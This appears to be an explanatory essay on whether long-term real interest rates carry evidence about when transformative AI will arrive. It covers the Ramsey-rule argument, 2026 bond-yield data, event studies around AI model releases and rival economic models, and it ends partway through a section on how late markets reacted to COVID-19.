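# Slow Market Reactions to COVID-19 and Housing Risk, and What They Mean for Interest Rates as Evidence on Transformative AI

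## Why would interest rates say anything about when transformative AI arrives?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or that could end humanity. Forecasts of its arrival range from a few years away to several decades, and they can't be tested against past cases because nothing like it has happened before. Some economists have looked for evidence in the bond market instead. They reason that investors who expected transformative AI soon would have little reason to save for the distant future, so long-term interest rates would be far higher than they are. The interest-rate argument is that the actual level of rates is therefore evidence that the technology is not close.

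The version of the argument that later papers cite comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in January 2023. Critics reply that stock markets reacted weeks late to COVID-19 and credit markets reacted years late to the risk in US housing, so bond markets could be late on AI too. Both the argument and the reply take a good deal for granted.

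### The saving decision behind a real interest rate

A real interest rate is the return on a loan after subtracting inflation. If a bond pays 5% a year and prices rise by 3%, the holder's purchasing power grows by about 2%. Nobody knows what inflation will be over the next thirty years, so researchers long had to estimate it and subtract the estimate from the yield on ordinary bonds. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, which the US government first issued in 1997, remove most of that guesswork. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is an imperfect market measure of the real rate. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the first paper version of their post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) note that TIPS yields also include compensation for uncertainty about future rates and for TIPS being harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries, but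 they judge these distortions to be fairly small.

Whoever lends money gives up consumption now for consumption later. How much extra people want in return is the subject of the Ramsey rule, a standard formula in macroeconomics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ (sigma) measures how strongly people want to keep their consumption even over time. People discount the future partly because they would rather have things now and partly because they may not be alive later. The σg term makes the interest rate higher when people expect their consumption to grow. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years will get much less out of an extra hundred dollars then than now. That person wants to borrow, or at least save less, so it takes a higher rate to persuade anyone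 to lend.

Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and ρ at 1%. With growth of 2% a year, r is 1% + 2%, or 3%. A common benchmark for AI-driven "explosive growth" is 30% a year, which makes r 1% + 30%, or 31%. In the bond data they use, real rates have never passed 5%. The result depends on σ, and economists disagree about its value. The usual estimates run from about 0.5 to 5, so the same 28-point jump in growth could add 14 to 140 points to the real rate, and even a 14-point rise would be obvious.

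A risk of extinction raises r by raising ρ. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity is gone next year, and that incomes will be the same as today if it survives. Someone who borrows $10 at a zero rate would repay only $5 on average, so everybody wants to borrow. If s is the probability of survival, and people don't otherwise discount the future, borrowing remains a bargain until r rises enough that s(1 + r) = 1. When s is one half, r must be 100%. An extinction risk of 1% a year adds about one percentage point to r.

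Expecting a catastrophe raises interest rates only if nobody would be left to spend the savings. If people expect to survive in poverty, they save more to prepare and rates fall. There is no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, because there is no record of how that risk has changed over time. The 2023 post instead uses evidence about individuals. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people invest more in their future when they expect to live longer, but they can't show how large the effect on a national interest rate would be.

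The evidence is better for growth. Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following ten to twenty years, and found that higher yields were followed by higher growth. The periods overlap and the four economies tend to move together, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points. Their November 2023 paper added long-range surveys of professional forecasters from 89 countries and shocks to growth expectations derived from patents, and found the same relationship. None of these samples contains anything like 30% growth, so applying the pattern to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

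The argument relies on long-term real rates. Over a year or two, central banks move real rates to fight inflation, and a rate that is too high causes low growth, but over decades growth drives rates. The argument also relies on bonds more than stocks. Under the Ramsey rule, the prospects of extinction and fast growth both raise the real rate, but their effects on share prices can offset each other, since extinction would make shares worthless while fast growth might raise profits. Even fast growth alone could lower share prices, because higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits.

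### What the 2023 model gives

Because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, Chow and colleagues built a version of the rule that uses probabilities. For the baseline, they used a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated when there would be enough computing power to match the human brain. They smoothed it into a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036, and 4% a year through 2052. They assumed that if it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is "unaligned", meaning that its goals conflict with human values, and humanity dies out. Otherwise, annual growth jumps from 1.8% to 30%. They kept ρ at 1% and σ at 1.

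With no prospect of transformative AI, the model's 30-year real rate is 2.8%, which is just 1.8% plus 1%. On the Cotra timelines it is 5.9%. Shorter timelines push it up quickly. These are all calculations from early 2023, when 2027 was five years away:

| Probability of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate above the no-AI level |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
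| 45% by 2043 (Cotra timelines) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

After transformative AI arrives, a bond is worth almost nothing to its owner, who is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. Lenders therefore want compensation for the chance of arrival, much as they would for the chance of a default. A 50% chance of arrival within ten years works out to about 6.7% a year, and the model adds 6.5 percentage points to interest rates. If the 50% chance is within five years, the annual chance is about 13% and the model adds 13 points. Someone who in December 2026 sees a 50% chance of arrival in the next five years, and keeps the other inputs, should expect about the same 13-point increase.

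It also explains why investors should ask for nearly the same return whether they expect utopia or extinction. Raising the probability of unaligned AI from 0% to 100% only moves the baseline rate from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The model is much more sensitive to scenarios where the economy does badly but the world doesn't end. People value money most when they are poor, so even a small chance of stagnation has a large effect. With a 20% chance by 2053 that the economy stops growing, the Cotra timelines add 2.1 percentage points instead of three. When growth is uncertain, the rule also subtracts a term for its variance, V: r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V (assuming lognormal growth). News about AI that raised both expected growth and the uncertainty around it could therefore leave the real rate unchanged.

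Actual rates were far below these figures. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 the UK sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at minus 2.4%. Even without AI, the model predicts 2.8% rather than the actual 1.6%, so the differences between its scenarios are more informative than the rate it predicts for each one. Rates have risen since. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, a podcast interview from 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. That is still low relative to what the model predicts under short timelines. Halperin claims only that the level of rates can rule out a confident market forecast of 30% growth soon, and that it would be hard to infer 5% growth from it.

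The paper has gone through several revisions. The November 2023 version rewrote the rule as r = ρ + g/σ, where σ is the inverse of the σ in the post, so readers comparing the two could easily confuse them. The current version, from June 2026, is titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. It makes the same central claim as the 2023 version, but an appendix now lists models in which faster growth from AI would leave real rates flat or lower them. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) describe the paper's main empirical finding as a positive correlation across countries between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of bond yields updated in July 2026.

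### Two readings of low rates

Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next few decades and investors have priced bonds accordingly, or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come. In the second case, anyone who knows better can borrow cheaply or bet on higher rates. They lean towards long timelines, but call their argument one of several models a forecaster should use.

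They lean that way because of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by trading on it. Under this hypothesis, a price can turn out to be wildly wrong and still have been the best guess available at the time. But if a price were predictably too high, investors would have an incentive to sell until it wasn't. Chow and colleagues estimate that a three-point rise in long-term rates would move the value of US Treasury bonds alone by about $1 trillion, and it is hard to believe that professional investors would ignore a chance to profit on that scale.

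They add two examples of share prices that seemed to reflect information the public didn't have. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices appear to have pointed to the responsible contractor before any official finding. In 1954, after news of hydrogen bomb tests, the shares of lithium producers rose 461% while those of radioactive metal producers stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian worked out from the share prices that lithium was the secret ingredient, and his employer, the RAND Corporation, suppressed his paper.

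These stories are a poor match for AI. In both, the event had already happened, somebody knew the answer, and a handful of companies stood to gain or lose. Neither shows that investors can price a technology decades ahead. Chow and colleagues seem aware of this gap, since they list tests of how well markets forecast over longer horizons as future work.

David Beckworth, the host of the Mercatus interview, asked Halperin about a more recent episode. In February 2026, an essay by Citrini describing mass white-collar unemployment in 2028 spread widely online, and the stock market fell, allegedly in response. Halperin took this as a sign of how forward-looking financial markets are, but it can just as well count against their efficiency. The essay was fiction, written as if looking back from the future, and if prices already reflected what the public knew about AI, it is not clear why a story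 should have moved them.

### The joint hypothesis problem

Even if investors were fully informed, low real rates would be evidence of long timelines only if something like the Ramsey rule governs bond prices. The economist Eugene Fama described the general problem in 1970. Testing whether a price is efficient requires comparing it with the correct price, which has to come from a model. Any test of market efficiency is therefore also a test of the pricing model, and if the test fails, the price alone can't show whether the market was inefficient or the model was wrong. The 2023 post acknowledges this difficulty, known as the joint hypothesis problem.

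So low rates could have a third explanation, besides long timelines and market error, if investors expect transformative AI soon but bonds don't react as the rule predicts. People disagree about how seriously to take this possibility. The 2023 post claims that explosive growth would raise real rates "under every mainstream economic model", but the paper that followed allowed for exceptions. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, a boom that lifts all incomes equally gives them no reason to save less. If AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich people become. The 2025 post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, likewise objected that economic growth is not really one thing. These exceptions concern only growth, so a risk of extinction would still raise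 rates.

The economist Caleb Maresca has built models that give opposite predictions. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumed that each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the AI is invented, and found that interest rates rise substantially beforehand. In a later Maresca model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may miss out on those gains, or see their wages lose value, and so expect to become poorer even as the economy grows rapidly.

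In 2023, Chow and colleagues thought inequality was a minor problem because investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the people who gain from AI would set the interest rate through their desire to spend. In Maresca's later model, those people do not set the rate.

The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, describes another way transformative AI could lead to low interest rates. In the scenarios it published in June 2026, transformative AI raises the natural rate of interest (the real rate in an economy free of temporary shocks) unless workers lose so much income to automation that too few customers remain to buy what the machines produce. In that case, the natural rate rises at first and later falls below its starting point.

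The problem also appears in data. Andrews and Farboodi tracked US bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that yields fell. If a simple model in the spirit of the Ramsey rule is correct, the average release would have lowered investors' expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or else lowered the yearly probability they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or a world without scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total would be about 1.5 or 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress convinced investors that AI matters much less than they had thought. Andrews and Farboodi consider the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and they turn to alternatives. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*,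 used different methods and also found that long-run real rates fell around AI news.

The growth half of the interest-rate argument therefore looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2023. The extinction half has held up better in theory, but almost no data supports it.

### The objection from COVID-19 and housing

The critics who bring up COVID-19 and housing make a different complaint. They can accept the Ramsey rule in full. What they doubt is that investors have taken in the public information about AI. Written out in steps, their objection runs like this:

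1. Before the COVID-19 crash of 2020 and before the US housing collapse, the public had credible warnings of very large losses.
2. Prices took weeks to reflect the warnings about COVID-19 and years to reflect those about housing.
3. So investors can leave public information about a huge event out of prices for a long time.
4. Investors could be doing the same with public information about transformative AI.
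5. Real rates would then be low whether transformative AI is near or far, so their level is little evidence either way.

Each step relies on an unstated assumption. Calling prices late assumes that investors could have told good warnings from bad ones at the time. People remember the warnings that came true, but if most alarms about pandemics and house prices had been false, ignoring them may have been a sensible policy that failed twice. The joint hypothesis problem also applies here, since prices can only be late relative to some model of the right price. Prices that barely moved after a warning might have been a fair average of a likely mild outcome and an unlikely terrible one.

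A general claim about investors based on COVID-19 and housing assumes that those two episodes are typical. Critics picked them because markets failed, just as Chow and colleagues picked Challenger and lithium because markets succeeded. We can't estimate how often markets fail from four examples chosen for their outcomes.

Applying the lesson to AI assumes that whatever held prices back before is holding them back now. That could be false, because AI may move at a different speed, its progress may be easier or harder to verify, or an investor who is right about it may have no good trade to make or no use for the winnings. Nearly four years after January 2023, real rates have still not reached the levels that the model gives for short timelines. A delay of years, as with housing, could explain that, but a delay of a few weeks, as with COVID-19, could explain it only if the evidence that would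 end the delay has yet to appear.

The last step doesn't follow from the fact that investors could be late, because low rates can still be more probable under long timelines than under short ones. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose low rates are certain if transformative AI is far off, and have a 50% chance if it is near because investors are late half the time. Seeing low rates should then still double the odds on long timelines. The objection weakens the evidence, but wipes it out only if investors are nearly always late to react to this kind of development.

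The size of the delays therefore matters, and measuring them takes three dates. The warning date is when a credible public warning first appeared, the confirmation date is when public data made the event hard to deny, and the repricing date is when prices moved to match. A lag can run to the repricing date from either of the other two, and the choice can decide the argument. Counting from the warning date makes investors look slow, because we know in hindsight which warning deserved attention. Counting from the confirmation date is more generous, perhaps too generous, since investors who react only once an event is undeniable have not forecast it.

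## What is the bond market saying in late 2026?

Lenders to the US government now earn more after inflation than at almost any time in the past twenty years. In that sense real rates are high, though the objection from COVID-19 and housing assumes they are low. If they are high because investors have begun to price in transformative AI, there is less delay to explain, and perhaps none. So it matters how far yields have risen and how much of the rise AI could explain.

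### How far real yields have risen

The 30-year real Treasury yield rose from a monthly average of minus 0.44% in November 2021 to 1.40% in December 2022 (the month ended at about 1.6%) and 2.73% in May 2026, according to Federal Reserve data in the inflation-indexed version of FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. Between those last two dates, it reached 2.48% in October 2023, slipped below 2% twice over the following year, and passed 2.6% in May 2025.

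The Treasury auctioned 30-year TIPS twice in 2026. In February the real yield was 2.473%. In August the same bond sold at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at such an auction since October 2001 (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). Its price fell from close to face value in February to 88% of face value in August. The August yield would probably have passed 3% if the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had not announced the day before that the government would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds. The announcement briefly lowered 30-year yields by about nine basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

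Ten-year real yields have risen too. The yield was 2.36% on 13 July 2026, compared with 2.06% a year earlier and a long-run average of 0.99%, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, which uses Treasury data.

The timing doesn't fit an AI explanation very well. In the twelve months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the average 30-year real yield rose from minus 0.44% to 1.60% while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to fight inflation. It rose another 1.4 percentage points by the August auction, so about three-fifths of the total increase came before most investors had given generative AI much thought. Real yields can also exceed 3% without investors expecting transformative AI, as they did in October 2001, when 30-year TIPS sold at a yield of 3.465%.

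### What pushed yields up

Enna estimates that ordinary 30-year Treasuries yielded roughly 5.23% at the August auction. The difference between that and the TIPS yield is the breakeven rate, the inflation rate at which both bonds would pay the same. It was 2.26%, and had stayed between 2.20% and 2.30% for two years. The ten-year market looks similar. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) compares late-September yields with those at the end of February and finds that most of the rise was in real rates.

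The breakeven rate barely moved in 2026, though it would have risen if lenders feared decades of higher inflation. This complicates the most common explanation for the year's rise in yields, which is inflation. Enna attributes most of the rise to the inflation shock from the war in Iran, and some to heavier government and corporate borrowing. Inflation can still raise real yields if investors expect the Federal Reserve to respond with higher short-term rates. *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield*, a note from the bond manager PIMCO, favours this explanation.

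It probably can't explain the whole rise at thirty years. If investors expect short-term real rates to be one percentage point higher for three years, the thirty-year average rises by only a tenth of a point. A half-point rise between February and August requires either a much longer period of high rates or a bigger term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up their money in long bonds.

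Government deficits are the other common explanation for higher rates. Christensen and Rudebusch listed 52 pieces of US budget news between January 2020 and September 2025, most of which pointed to larger deficits. They then added up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate of interest over the three days around each piece of news. The estimates are derived from TIPS prices after removing the term premium. They rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from their lows in 2020 or 2021. The days around budget news account for 0.23 points of that rise, about a fifth, and this effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The sample ends before the 2026 rise, and the estimates exclude any effect of deficits on the term premium.

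AI companies have become enormous borrowers. In Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), Thomas Urano of the investment firm Sage Advisory puts AI capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year, rising to nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Bonds that finance data centres compete with Treasuries for the same buyers. Two fund managers argue in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) that this competition is raising long-term yields, although one adds that the corporate bond market isn't deep enough for investors to abandon Treasuries altogether.

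The size of the effect depends on how similar the two kinds of bond are. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that the competition is strongest when investors regard the borrowers as nearly as safe as the government. Since borrowing picked up in autumn 2025, many of the big cloud companies have had to pay a larger premium over Treasuries, which makes their bonds a poorer substitute. PIMCO thinks the whole explanation is overstated for 2026 but allows that AI debt could affect yields over several years.

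Even if AI borrowing explains a good part of the rise, that is weak evidence that anyone expects transformative AI. In the Ramsey rule, rates rise because people expect to be much richer, or dead, and so don't want to save. Companies that borrow to build data centres raise rates by competing for savings, and they would do so even if they expected only a profitable new industry. Urano compares the spending to a federal stimulus or infrastructure programme, which can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting 30% growth.

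Expected productivity bears more directly on the interest-rate argument, but policymakers disagree about whether it will raise or lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who expects AI to raise the natural rate because firms will invest more and households, counting on higher wages, may save less. Barr had already modestly raised his own estimate of the rate for this reason. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve chair, calls AI "structurally disinflationary", which would allow lower interest rates for some time.

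### How much transformative AI the rise could contain

Suppose, very generously, that AI caused the entire 1.4-point increase in the 30-year real yield since the end of 2022, from 1.6% to 2.97%. The table compares this increase with the number of points the 2023 model adds for different timelines. The last column instead assumes that AI caused a fifth of the increase, or about 0.3 points. This share is only illustrative, since none of the explanations above includes a reliable estimate of AI's contribution.

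| Probability of transformative AI | Points the model adds | Share covered by the whole rise | Share covered by a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 | 127% | 25% |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 | 47% | 9% |
| 50% within ten years | 6.5 | 22% | 4% |
| 50% within five years | 13.0 | 11% | 2% |

In the model, each percentage point of the rise corresponds to roughly a 1% chance of arrival per year, so a rise of 1.4 points implies about a 25% chance within twenty years and 7% within five. A fifth of that rise implies about a 5% chance within twenty years and 1.4% within five.

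The whole rise since 2022 is large enough to fit a one-in-four chance of transformative AI over two decades, but far too small for someone who expects it within five or ten years. Even with a further half-point increase after August, all of it due to AI, the total rise would be less than a third of the 6.5 points. Relative to short timelines, then, rates are low in the sense the argument needs.

The model's 30-year rate without AI is 2.8%. The actual yield was 1.2 points below that at the end of 2022 and 0.2 points above it by August 2026. Comparing levels therefore suggests that AI was adding only 0.2 points in August 2026, while the change since 2022 suggests up to 1.4. Using the change avoids relying on the model to get the level of yields right, but it assumes that whatever held yields 1.2 points below the model in 2022 still does, and that investors had priced in no AI at that time.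 If they had already priced in some, the change understates the total effect. Still, yields in 2022 were too low to include several points from AI, unless something else was lowering rates by as much.

The rise since the low of November 2021 is 3.4 points, slightly more than the model adds for Cotra's timelines. But two of those points came in the year before ChatGPT's release.

### What yields do around AI news

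Long-term trends in bond yields reflect wars, budgets and central bank policy as well as AI. Event studies try to isolate one influence by looking only at price changes around the dates when news about it came out. If investors reason according to the Ramsey rule, real yields should rise when AI progress turns out faster than expected.

Andrews and Farboodi tracked Treasury yields around 30 model releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, starting 30 trading days before each release and ending 30 days after. This long window allows for leaks and slow market reactions. Yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed down for six weeks. The decline typically started ten to fifteen trading days before the release, by which time outside experts had sometimes already tried the model.

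They then sorted the releases as good or bad news about the pace of progress, using the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, for when the first general AI system would appear. The forecast date moved closer when 17 of the releases came out and further away when 13 did. Yields fell clearly around the first group and changed little around the second.

To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 random sets of dates from the same years and checked how often these produced moves as extreme as the real ones. For all 30 releases together, after a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates did so about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on each side, and 13% with 30 days. For the good-news releases alone, the figures are 0.7% and 4%. The fall remains, though it is sometimes weaker, when they drop up to three releases or control for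 economic surprises and the tone of the news.

The long windows are still a worry because they overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, in a period of roughly 840. An average day therefore falls inside about two windows, and a regression has to separate the effects of overlapping releases. The overlap is heavier in 2025, which has more than half of the dates.

It is also odd that the bond market moved while the stock market didn't. Nvidia makes the chips that several of the labs depend on, yet its share price behaved much the same around releases as on random dates, apart from brief departures early in the window, and so did the S&P 500. AI's other effects on share prices may have offset higher expected profits, or something other than AI may have been moving bonds.

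Christensen and Rudebusch used windows of only three days, which leaves much less room for unrelated news. Their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points around 26 AI release dates up to September 2025, although they rose by about a percentage point or more overall. The raw ten-year TIPS yield fell further, by an average of 1.29 basis points a day on the 75 days around AI releases, or nearly one percentage point in total. On the 1,356 other trading days since the start of 2020, it rose by a total of about 2.6 percentage points. The statistical evidence for these falls is moderate, since most are significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

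A percentage point is a large move to attribute to 75 days of product launches. Björkegren suspected that the choice of launches was responsible. Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning that outsiders can use them but can't download them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. The 30-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points in the 15 trading days on either side of a closed release, and rose by 11 to 15 around an open one. Yields on inflation-linked bonds moved less, falling by 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases and rising by 7 to 9 around open ones. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero.

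Technological progress alone doesn't easily explain this, because the two kinds of model use similar technology and Metaculus forecasts moved about equally around both. Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that brought forecasts closer and those that pushed them back, the distinction that matters most in Andrews and Farboodi's results. The samples differ, so both findings could be right. The split between open and closed models may arise because open models let many more firms build their own AI systems, and those firms borrow to do it. But the rise around open releases is statistically weaker than the fall around closed ones, and in several tests it is indistinguishable from the general trend.

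Three studies with different windows and samples failed to find that long-term yields rise when a leading lab releases a major closed model. That is the safest conclusion. How far yields fall, and whether AI causes the fall, are much less certain.

### Can investors be inattentive and still react?

If the event studies are right, bond prices respond fairly quickly to AI news. In Björkegren's data, the move builds over the seven business days before a release and then levels off, which is inconsistent with investors taking months to notice the news.

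Christensen and Rudebusch tested a more specific kind of delay. Between the late 1990s and 2020, nearly all of the long decline in US bond yields happened in the three days around Federal Reserve meetings. One theory is that investors wait for these meetings to update their views about the distant future. If so, they might ignore an AI release and catch up at the next meeting. But since 2020 the natural-rate estimates have also fallen around the meetings, by an average of 23 basis points from their lows. Under the Ramsey rule, expecting faster growth from AI should raise rates, so even if investors are catching up on AI at the meetings, the estimates are moving in the wrong direction.

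Investors might be learning between events, from company earnings, rumours or watching colleagues use the tools. Christensen and Rudebusch raise this possibility, which an event study can't detect. Yields did rise on ordinary days, which is consistent with this explanation but also with every other explanation for the rise.

Investors can also follow AI closely and still ignore transformative AI. A trader may read a model release as news about next year's inflation, or about how many chips a cloud company will order, and adjust bond prices by a tenth of a point without ever having considered 30% growth or human extinction. Andrews and Farboodi take the size and persistence of the moves as a sign that investors take transformative effects seriously. That seems too strong, given how many ordinary channels connect AI with interest rates.

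At longer maturities, ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS, which suggests that investors lowered their inflation forecasts. A change in the perceived risk of extinction can't fully explain this difference. An ordinary Treasury and a TIPS bond that mature on the same day are equally worthless if nobody is alive to collect, so a change in that risk alone should move their prices by the same percentage. Beliefs about extinction may still have changed too.

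So the bond market as a whole is not inattentive, though investors may still be inattentive to the most extreme outcomes. Slowness also doesn't easily explain why yields would fall on good news about AI, because investors who underreact would still push yields up, but by too little. If investors push yields down, they must be reasoning differently from the Ramsey rule or reacting to something it leaves out.

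### Models in which AI keeps rates low

Economists have proposed several mechanisms that could do this. Maresca's two opposing models are the most useful to compare because they are based on a similar worry about AI.

In Maresca's 2025 model, households compete for shares of the AI labour that will take over their jobs and wages. Each household's share is proportional to (k/K)^λ, where k is the capital the household owns, K is the average, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly wealth affects the share. With λ at 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more of the AI labour. Households therefore try to accumulate capital before the AI arrives. Because they all do this, none gains a larger share, and they all consume less in the meantime.

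In the model, interest rates rise even though so much saving lowers the return that capital earns in production. Capital also gives its owner a claim on future AI labour, and a bond doesn't, so borrowers have to pay bondholders enough extra interest to make up for the lost claim. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when wealth has no influence on who gets the AI labour.

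In Maresca's 2026 model, the people who set the price of safe bonds don't share in the gains from AI. They hold bonds as insurance against AI, so they accept a low return. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6% to more than 20%, and bond yields of every maturity fall slightly, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

The difference depends on whether bond buyers could buy a stake in AI instead. If they can, bonds have to offer higher yields to attract them, so rates rise, but if they can't, or don't, rates can fall while the economy booms. Real investors include both kinds, and it isn't obvious which sets the yield on a 30-year TIPS bond. Under the 2026 model, the evidence would also lie in the gap between expected returns on shares and on bonds rather than in the level of bond yields, and that gap is harder to observe.

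Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, relies on the saving habits of the rich. AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, and owners save more of it the wealthier they become. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is again the rate at which people discount the future, W is the owners' wealth, and θ (theta) is how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θW is one third, the rate is 3%. If AI triples the owners' wealth, θW becomes 1 and the rate drops to 2%.

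Andrews and Farboodi cite an earlier version of this model as a reason for yields to fall on good AI news. But in the July 2026 version, the interest rate rises during the investment boom and ends up lower only after the data centres have been built. AI companies are spending more than $750 billion a year, so 2026 looks like the boom. A 30-year bond covers both periods, so its yield could still fall. If investors expect rates to be one percentage point higher for five years and half a point lower for the next twenty-five, the average falls by a quarter of a point.

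Caballero's model also includes the growth effect. Outside the final steady state, the interest rate equals ρ, minus a term for the desire to hold wealth, plus the growth rate of consumption, which is the growth term in the Ramsey rule with σ set to 1. The model explains how AI could leave rates lower after a burst of growth ends, but it is much less informative about an economy growing at 30% a year.

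The third mechanism is that faster growth makes US government debt safer. It raises tax revenue while much of public spending stays the same, so investors demand less compensation for holding the debt. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) start from official budget estimates, in which productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points slower each year for a decade reduces revenue by $572 billion and spending on mandatory programmes such as Social Security by only $43 billion. They calculate that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. They put the resulting fall in ordinary Treasury yields at 70 basis points in one passage and 101 in another, so the figure is rough. The actual fall around 17 AI releases was 6.6 basis points over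 three days and 9.0 over fifteen.

Some of the evidence goes against them. A credit default swap on US government debt pays the buyer if the government defaults, so its price should drop if the debt has become safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in that price around AI releases. The mechanism also doesn't explain why estimates of the natural rate fell, since these are supposed to exclude compensation for risk. Congress could also use up the windfall, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s by cutting taxes in 2001 and 2003.

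Removing all compensation for risk from Treasury yields might lower them by a percentage point or two, which couldn't offset the 28 points that a jump in growth from 2% to 30% adds under the Ramsey rule. Safer debt can therefore explain small falls in yields on moderately good news, but it couldn't keep yields low if investors expected explosive growth. Of the models here, only Maresca's second comes close to combining low yields with explosive growth, with growth of 11% and a safe rate near zero. None of them would keep yields low if belief in imminent extinction were widespread.

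If one of these mechanisms is at work, low rates reflect a failure of the pricing model rather than a market lag. In a lag, investors who had overlooked transformative AI would eventually see the evidence, and yields would jump towards the levels in the table. If Maresca's second model is right, yields would stay low even if investors were certain of a boom. COVID-19 and housing are precedents for investors reacting late, but they have no bearing on whether well-informed investors who expect transformative AI would want a higher return on a Treasury bond.

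## How late were markets on COVID-19?

On 19 February 2020 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, closed at a record high of 3,386. Chinese health authorities had confirmed a month earlier that a new coronavirus was spreading from person to person, and by then the city of Wuhan had been in lockdown for almost four weeks. The index fell 34% from that record by 23 March, according to *What Do Index Options Teach Us About COVID-19?* (Jackwerth, 2020).

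Critics of the interest-rate argument cite COVID-19 to show that investors can overlook an obvious disaster. US shares did react late, counting from January, but several other markets reacted much sooner. It is less clear that investors made a mistake.

### Counting from the warning and from the confirmation

The World Health Organization (WHO) received reports of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and Chinese scientists announced a new virus on 8 January. Neither event gave investors much reason to sell American shares, since the virus might not have passed easily between people. The fairest date for the warning to investors is 20 January, when the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan confirmed on Chinese state television that it was spreading between people. Three days later the government locked down Wuhan and several nearby cities, which affected about 57 million people,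 according to *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020).

The confirmation date is harder to determine. By the end of January, fewer than 150 people outside mainland China had a confirmed infection. From 21 February, outbreaks in Italy, Iran and South Korea grew to hundreds of cases. Italy recorded its first deaths on Saturday 22 February and put almost 50,000 people under lockdown the next day. On Monday, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of big US companies, lost about 1,000 points (The Christian Science Monitor, *Dow drops 1,000 points as virus fear spreads beyond China*, 2020).

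| News | Days to the first large fall (24 February) | Days to the low (23 March) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January: China confirms spread between people | 35 | 63 |
| 23 January: Wuhan lockdown | 32 | 60 |
| 30 January: WHO declares an international emergency | 25 | 53 |
| 21 February: outbreak in Italy | 3 | 31 |

From the warning date to the first large fall, the lag is five weeks. From the confirmation date, it is a weekend.

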